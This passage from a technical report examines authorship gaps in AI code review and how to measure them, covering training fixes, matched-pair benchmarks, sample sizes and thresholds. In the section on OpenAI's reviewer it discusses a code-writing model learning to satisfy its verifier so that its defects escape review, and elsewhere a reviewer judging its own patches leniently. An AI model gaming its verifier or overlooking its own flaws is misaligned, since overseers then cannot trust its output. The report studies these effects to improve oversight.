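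Weighting the training data cannot correct for a difference between human and agent code in how appearance relates to defects. Suppose 10% of tidy changes by humans are defective, compared with 30% of tidy changes by agents, and the training data contains only human code. A team expects more tidy code from agents, so it counts each tidy change three times. The share of defective changes among them is still 10%, so the reviewer will still underestimate the rate in agents' code. The team can correct this only by training on agents' changes that are labeled as defective or not.

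**Minimising the worst group's loss** drops the average altogether. The objective is to make

the larger of L_people and L_agents

as small as possible. Imagine a choice between two reviewers with equal false-alarm rates. The first finds 70% of the defects in human code and 50% in agents' code, and the second finds 64% and 62%. With 5% agents' code, the first has the better average recall, 69% against 63.9%. Judged by its worst group, the second is clearly better, 62% against 50%.

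The team has to decide whether it is willing to miss six more defects in every 100 in its own developers' code to achieve this. The benefit may also be small. If the labels on agents' code are often wrong, the loss on that group stays high whatever the model learns, and training keeps sacrificing performance on human code to try to reduce it. The method also needs every training example labelled with its author, which is difficult when records credit agents' pull requests to people. Treating all agents as a single group could hide the fact that a reviewer does well on Codex's code and badly on Claude Code's. Splitting the group would help, but the smallest groups might then have so few examples that the model memorises them.

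**Augmentation by style normalisation** adds a normalised copy of each change to the training data. If n(x) is the normalised copy and y the label, training minimises

loss(x, y) + loss(n(x), y)

The two versions of the coupon function crash on the same orders, so both are labeled "defective". The reviewer can no longer rely on a docstring to judge both correctly. A developer could also penalize the reviewer for scoring the two versions differently.

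The label has to remain true after normalisation, but if the defect is a comment that states the wrong discount, removing the comment removes the defect. The method also doesn't change the code's structure, so it doesn't help with a missing check or a crash that depends on two files. The experiment in which Claude Haiku lost its preference for its own code makes the idea plausible, but that experiment normalised the code at the time of judging and measured preferences. It didn't train a reviewer on both versions or count the defects a reviewer found.

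Experiments support mixing across AI authors, but none yet support it across human and AI authors. The case for using the other three methods to close a gap between human and AI authors rests on reasoning about how they work. Each of the three fixes a different problem, so it would help a team to find out why its reviewer misses agents' defects before choosing one.

### How OpenAI trains and equips its reviewer

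OpenAI treats automatically checking code while training Codex and reviewing finished pull requests as separate tasks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier for both could fail at both. The two tasks differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. A check during training can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer has to deal with unclear goals, incomplete specifications and changing conventions, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

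They also worry that if the code-writing model learns to satisfy the verifier too well, it may pick up habits that make its code harder to review, such as overly cautious or stylised output. This alone could create an authorship gap. Suppose the verifier never flags a missing coupon check. Training would then do nothing to discourage code without the check, and if the same verifier reviewed the pull request, it would miss the problem again. Human-written code hasn't gone through this selection, so its mistakes would be less concentrated among the kinds the verifier misses.

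Separate training should reduce this risk, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a shared verifier. The separation is also partial, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. In OpenAI's own test, the reviewer still had lower recall on Codex's code, so separate training hasn't removed the gap.

OpenAI has stronger evidence for giving the reviewer better tools. People rated AI reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 raised many important issues but also many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it raised more important issues and fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, a version with dedicated training, improved further and made fewer wrong or unimportant comments.

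Trębacz and colleagues could also use instructions to move the reviewer between reporting only the most critical problems and sharing as many findings as possible. A team could therefore ask for more findings on agents' pull requests without retraining the reviewer. Like any lower threshold, this would mainly help a reviewer that reports too few problems, not one that can't tell agents' good code from their bad code.

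OpenAI's published ratings don't separate human-written changes from AI-written ones, so we don't know whether tools narrow the gap between the two or just raise recall on all code. The effect probably depends on the type of mistake. Running the code exposes a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it exposes a missing limit on discounts only if the reviewer thinks to try a 150% discount.

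## How should consistency across authors be measured?

To measure an authorship gap, a team needs human-written and AI-written code that differ in little besides the author. OpenAI's recall test included confirmed defects from both, but they came from unrelated pull requests, so the defects in Codex's code may have been harder to find. Adding more unrelated pull requests wouldn't fix that, so a team has to build its test around tasks that a person and an agent have both solved.

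### Four versions of every task

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient place to start. It contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with its original human fix, and many agents' attempts at the same issues are public. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that comparing reviews of human and agent fixes is practical. Four project maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests and 47 of the original human ones without being told where any of them came from. An AI reviewer could take the maintainers' place.

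Two solutions to the same issue share a repository and a language, so the team only has to match them on size. To test whether authorship matters apart from size, it could keep only the pairs in which the longer diff is at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. But if an agent habitually writes sprawling changes, this filter removes some of the changes its reviewer will face, so the team should also publish the result for all pairs. SWE-bench can provide little evidence about sprawling changes, since the human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

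Next, the team checks that both solutions work and puts the same defect into a copy of each. Suppose a person and an agent each wrote coupon code that handles orders without a coupon. The team deletes that handling from both copies, then confirms that the same test, an order without a coupon, now fails in each and that nothing else has changed. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) made 34 defective patches by deleting one necessary piece, such as an import or a branch, from an official fix. It didn't do the same to agents' patches, which would have produced matched pairs.

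Some defects can't be added to both versions, because the agent may have solved the problem in a way that never needed the deleted check. The team has to drop those pairs and should report how many, since they are probably the pairs in which the two authors' code differs most.

Each task now has four versions: one sound and one defective from the person, and one of each from the agent. The sound versions matter as much as the defective ones because they show how often a reviewer rejects acceptable code. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised but unchecked summary of each patch, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

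### Which comparison answers which question

The reviewer then sees each version under several conditions, always in a separate request. The team chooses the displayed author and conversation format regardless of who really wrote the code.

| Question | What the team changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code itself matter? | Real author: person or agent | No name shown, new conversation |
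| Does the label matter? | Displayed author: nobody, a person or an agent | The diff and the conversation |
| Does self-review matter? | Position of the patch: the user's message or the reviewer's own earlier reply | The patch, with no name shown |
| Does sharing a model matter? | Which of two models wrote the code, and which of them reviews it | No name shown, new conversation |

The self-review comparison needs a control, because a patch in an earlier reply might be harder to judge regardless of who wrote it. Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of its own broken patches in a new conversation and 55% when they appear in its earlier reply. Suppose also that placing another model's broken patches in that earlier reply lowers the rate from 70% to 66%. The format then accounts for 4 points of the 15-point drop, and the other 11 come from the model judging its own work.

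The last comparison works similarly. If reviewer A finds 50% of the defects in its own code and 65% in B's, the defects in A's code might just be harder to find. But if B finds 60% in A's code and 61% in its own, A's code is only about 1 point harder for B. That leaves about 14 points of A's 15-point gap as a blind spot for its own work.

Small differences in wording can be mistaken for an effect of authorship. Khullar and colleagues tried several neutral introductions to a patch, such as asking the model to judge it fairly, and found only minor changes in the ratings. A team should run the same check on its own reviewer before attributing a 3-point difference to the author's name.

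### Inserted and natural defects

Inserting the same defect into human-written and AI-written code makes the comparison fair, but the defect may not resemble the mistakes that people or AI models make. Guo and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework, that few people would think of if asked to insert a bug. A setting was supposed to accept only true or false, and GPT-5.4 added a check for this and a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1.

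Natural defects have the opposite weakness, since a person and an agent seldom make the same mistake on the same task. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* found distinct defect profiles for the two, and a difference in profile can produce a gap by itself. Imagine a reviewer that finds 80% of wrong calculations and 30% of missing checks, whoever wrote the code. If wrong calculations make up 80% of people's defects and 40% of agents', its overall recall is

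people: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

agents: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

The 20-point gap affects anyone who relies on the reviewer, but it comes entirely from the different kinds of mistakes the two authors make. Giving the reviewer practice on missing checks would therefore shrink the gap, while hiding the author's name would have no effect. The team can only see this if it sorts both authors' defects into the same categories. Improta and colleagues did this with Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by type so that findings from different tools and languages can be compared.

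The mix of defects may well differ this much. Of the 85 defective patches that GPT-5.4 submitted in Guo and colleagues' main set, 76 left out required behaviour. A test made of altered numbers and reversed conditions would barely cover such omissions. A sensible evaluation therefore uses inserted defects to measure the effect of authorship and natural defects to measure what the reviewer will miss in practice.

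### Old patches and fresh ones

A fixed set of patches lets a team compare this month's reviewer with last month's. But the set becomes outdated as newer agents replace the ones that wrote the patches, and it can't show how a model treats code it has just generated. Some formats can't use fixed patches at all. Khullar and colleagues couldn't insert a ready-made patch into the same reply as a reasoning model's rating, partly because the model's interface doesn't allow it.

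Another problem with public tasks is that the reviewer may remember the answer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written Django patches. In a separate test, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of each issue and asked for the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it couldn't have copied from the issue, including all such lines for 38 of 67 issues.

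Memorization could badly distort a comparison between human and AI authors, because the human version is the one the reviewer has memorized. The reviewer might approve the correct human fix because it matches the memorized code, and catch an inserted bug because it doesn't. It would have no such help with the agent's version, so it would appear to be better at judging human code. This is conjecture, since Shen and colleagues tested only agents' patches. They did find that Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches when memory of the fix seemed decisive in its review and 46% otherwise, though harder patches might also explain the difference.

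The safest test material is private code or work that appeared after the reviewer was trained. A team could keep a fixed core of tasks for comparison over time and, for each test, have current agents solve them again. These agents should include the reviewer's own model, working in its normal format.

### Crediting findings that aren't on the list

For natural defects, somebody has to decide which changes are broken. A list of known issues makes scoring easy, but a reviewer that finds a real bug missing from the list gets no credit, or is marked down for a false alarm. Such lists can be incomplete even after repeated review. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, report that people went through the same 50 pull requests several times and on each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign of running out. At least three review tools had also independently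 raised each of 41 groups of concerns that weren't on the list.

If the list of known problems is more complete for people's code than for agents' code, new findings on agents' code will look like mistakes more often. Three methods can add missing problems to the list, but none makes it complete.

People can judge the new findings and credit any of them, but they disagree a lot. METR's maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human pull requests that their projects had merged. In *CR-Bench-v2*, agreement between pairs of expert developers on 60 review comments ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The judges should not know who wrote the code, and they should recheck every label, not only those the reviewer disputes. Shen and colleagues point out that if judges recheck only disputed labels, corrections can only favour the reviewer. When they rechecked all 90 of their own labels, eight changed from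 "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong".

Later bug fixes reveal defects that every reviewer overlooked. *CR-Bench-v2* starts from a fix, finds the pull request that last changed the repaired lines, and uses that pull request as the test. It keeps a case only if the lines trace back to exactly one pull request and a language model judges that a reviewer could have detected the problem. These filters reduced 2,294 fixes to 584. The method could work poorly for mistakes typical of agents, such as a missing check, because the fix may only add lines, and new lines have no history to trace. Agents' code is also newer on average, so its bugs have had less time to surface. A fair comparison would follow human and agent changes for the same number of months.

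Tests give the same answer every time, but they can be wrong about what counts as a defect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. Shen and colleagues called a patch wrong mainly when it passed the benchmark's own tests but failed a stronger set derived from the official fix. A model then judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the issue clearly required that behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches called wrong, and did not require it for 32.

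Strict tests could create an apparent authorship gap even when a reviewer treats both kinds of code alike. The tests are built so that the official fix passes, but an agent's equally good solution may fail. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones, regardless of author, and 20 of the 100 agent patches labelled defective are actually sound. It will flag 48 of the 80 defective patches and 2 of the 20 sound ones. Its measured recall will be 50% on agent code and 60% on human code, because the 18 sound patches it correctly passed count as missed defects.

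In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combine human judgement with tests in a benchmark called c-CRAB. They turn a human reviewer's comment into a test, have a coding agent revise the code according to the AI reviewer's comments, and run the test on the revision. The AI reviewer is therefore judged by the fix its comments lead to, rather than by their wording. In one case, the human reviewer wanted a field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a longer limit, and the revision failed the test. The benchmark still gives no credit for findings that no human raised.

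### Whose code do current benchmarks contain?

Most benchmarks for AI reviewers come from ordinary GitHub pull requests. The table compares the hand-checked pull requests in *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) with five collections from 2026.

| Benchmark or study | Whose code | Source of the labels | Results broken down by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWR-Bench | GitHub pull requests | Issues checked by people | Kind of issue |
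| CodeReviewBench | Merged GitHub pull requests, by default without those that bot accounts opened | What developers changed after the review | Tool, size, severity, language, domain |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Pull requests that introduced a bug in open-source Python projects | Later bug fixes | Bug category, impact, severity |
| c-CRAB | GitHub pull requests that people had reviewed | Tests made from people's comments | Review tool |
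| Guo and colleagues | Patches by three agents, plus intact and damaged official fixes | Mostly tests | Agent that wrote the patch |
| Shen and colleagues | Patches by many agents | Tests, then rechecked | Reviewing model and effort setting |

None of these breakdowns separates human from AI authors. Other recent benchmarks also group their results by something other than author type. For example, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests review over several rounds, groups its results by programming language.

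CodeReviewBench comes closest to having the necessary data, with more than 500,000 scored pull requests. Excluding bot accounts removes about 11% of them, but a team could score those separately instead. The comparison still wouldn't be clean, because some bots only update version numbers, and a lot of agents' work is submitted under a developer's name and would be counted as human. The scores also depend on what developers chose to fix, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's action rates.

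Guo and colleagues report results by author, and their automated review pipeline performed similarly on patches from two agents. It caught 76% of GPT-5.4's defective patches and 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it also rejected 66% and 67% of their good ones. The researchers also included human code with known defects, which they created by damaging official fixes. Because these defects were inserted and the agents' defects occurred naturally, the two groups differ in more than authorship, and the researchers sensibly don't pool them.

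Public collections of agents' pull requests, such as AIDev, record the author but don't list known defects. Using review comments to turn one into a benchmark would be difficult. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that AI wrote most of the comments on agents' pull requests, so a list of defects built from them would leave out whatever those AI reviewers missed.

### How many defects are enough?

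Suppose that a reviewer's true recall is 53% on human code and 46% on agents' code, to borrow the two percentages from OpenAI's action rates. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test that would wrongly report one only 5% of the time if there were none. With separate defects for each author, the number it needs per group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

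where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and error rate. Here that is 7.85 × (0.249 + 0.248) / 0.0049, or about 800 defects per author. With 100 per author, the 95% interval around a measured gap of 7 points would run from about −7 to 21.

The 800 defects must be independent. Defects in the same pull request tend to be caught or missed together, because a reviewer that misunderstands the change may miss them all. If each pull request has three defects and the correlation between them is 0.3, the team needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many defects, or nearly 1,300. A defect reviewed five times still counts as one defect toward that total.

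Matched pairs can need far fewer. When the same defect sits in both versions of a task, an easy one will usually be found twice and a hard one missed twice, and neither outcome says anything about authorship. Only the pairs with different outcomes do. Here is an invented result for 320 pairs:

| | Found in agent's version | Missed in agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Found in person's version | 127 | 43 |
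| Missed in person's version | 21 | 129 |

Recall is 170 of 320 on human code (53%) and 148 of 320 on agents' code (46%). The outcomes differ in 64 pairs, with the defect caught only in the human code in 43 and only in the agents' code in 21. If authorship made no difference, about 32 should fall each way, and a split this uneven would be unusual. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.006, and the 95% interval for the gap in recall is 2 to 12 points. If the defects in the two sets were unrelated, the same totals would give an interval of −1 to 15 points.

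The number of pairs needed is about 7.85 × s / (p₁ − p₂)², where s is the share of pairs with different outcomes. That comes to 320 pairs if s is 20% and 160 if it is 10%. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, s is about 50% and the number is 800 again, so pairing helps only to the extent that the versions are alike.

Shen and colleagues' study shows that a paired test can detect a difference in a small sample. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the same 55 wrong patches at low and high effort. At high effort it caught 13 that it had accepted at low effort, and at low effort it caught 1 that it had accepted at high effort. Those 14 patches are strong evidence of a difference between the effort levels. But each patch was identical in both conditions, and a person's and an agent's solutions differ more, so s will be higher. Random variation between runs also raises s, although none of the 20 reviews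 repeated at high effort changed the verdict.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of correct patches. In the same study, Opus rejected 2 of 35 correct patches, or 6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%. A false-alarm rate twice as high for one author would be a serious problem for developers, but testing 35 correct patches per author would probably not reveal it.

Consistency is harder to show than a gap, because a small study will usually miss a gap even where one exists. A team that wants to claim consistency should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. Shen and colleagues did this with a 15-point margin when they tested whether medium effort was as good as high. A 15-point margin would be very lenient for authorship. With a limit of 5 points either way, no true gap and an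 s of 20%, a team needs about 840 pairs for an 80% chance of showing consistency.

### One threshold, two recall rates

Many reviewers score each finding and report only those that score above a threshold. The invented figures below, which use a scale of 0 to 100, show what happens as a team lowers the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall, human code | False alarms, human code | Recall, agents' code | False alarms, agents' code |
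|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| 70 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 60 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 85% | 35% | 75% | 20% |

At a threshold of 70, the reviewer finds 60% of the defects in human code and 40% in agents' code. Its scores for agents' code run about 10 points lower, so at a threshold of 60 it does as well on agents' code as it does on human code at 70, finding 60% of the defects with a 10% false-alarm rate. If recall were plotted against the false-alarm rate, the curves for human and agents' code would coincide. If the false-alarm rate on agents' code at 60 were 25% instead, the agents' curve would lie below the human one, and no threshold would bring recall on agents' code up to the level for human code without more false alarms.

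A team should publish the ROC curves for human-written and AI-written code, along with the results at the threshold it uses. A single summary such as AUROC isn't enough, because two curves can cross and still have the same area beneath them, and only the end with few false alarms matters for a project that tolerates few of them. The team can set a separate threshold for agents' code, but it has to choose that threshold on one set of changes and test it on another. It also has to know whether a person or an agent wrote each change when the reviewer is in use.

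If a reviewer gives only a verdict, the team can still get several points on the curve by varying the instructions, from reporting only critical problems to reporting everything. Varying effort is less suitable, since it may change the reviewer's ability as well as its strictness. When Shen and colleagues raised Claude Haiku 5.5 from low to medium effort, it stopped 20 of the 55 wrong patches instead of 12, but its false alarms rose from 2 to 7 of the 35 correct ones. A lower threshold would have had about the same effect. With the same change in effort, Opus stopped 29 wrong patches instead of 18 and had no extra false alarms, so it had become better at distinguishing wrong patches from correct ones.

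### What a report should state

The table sets out the minimum, with entries from an imaginary report on the 320 pairs above.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Model and version, effort setting, full instructions, access to the repository and tests, threshold of 70 |
| Authors | 320 fixes by people from before 2022, and 320 by one named agent with its model version and date |
| How authorship is known | The team ran the agent itself |
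| Defects | Inserted by deletion, the same test failing in both versions, 41 pairs dropped |
| Context format | New conversation, no author shown |
| Recall | 53% for people, 46% for the agent, gap of 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12) |
| Recall by severity | High: 62% and 60% of 100 pairs. Lower: 49% and 40% of 220 pairs |
| False alarms | 10% and 9% of 320 sound versions each, with 3% called severe for both authors |

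Severity should have its own row because the authorship gap may be mostly among minor defects, as it is here, or mostly among defects that take a shop offline. Recall can vary a lot with severity. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a GPT-5.2 reviewer that revised its own findings caught 46% of high-severity defects and 27% of medium-severity ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) combines findings of different severity into a single score, counting a critical finding eight times as much as a low-severity one. This is useful for ranking reviewers but wouldn't show which severities an authorship gap affects.

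The reviewer's row is long because a result applies to the whole setup tested. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) says its own tests measured a particular workflow, with its tools, task descriptions and checks, rather than a model's general ability to review. A product's name isn't enough to identify the reviewer, since one product can run several models.

Results also go out of date. CodeReviewBench tracks review tools daily and found eight clear jumps or drops in scores across six tools. Five of the eight matched changes that the vendors had announced. For one tool, Qodo, 66% of the data came from a retired version that scored 13 points lower than its replacement. A team should rerun the test whenever the conversation format or the reviewer's model, instructions, tools or threshold changes. It should also do so when developers switch to a new coding agent or the vendor updates the agent's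 model, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.
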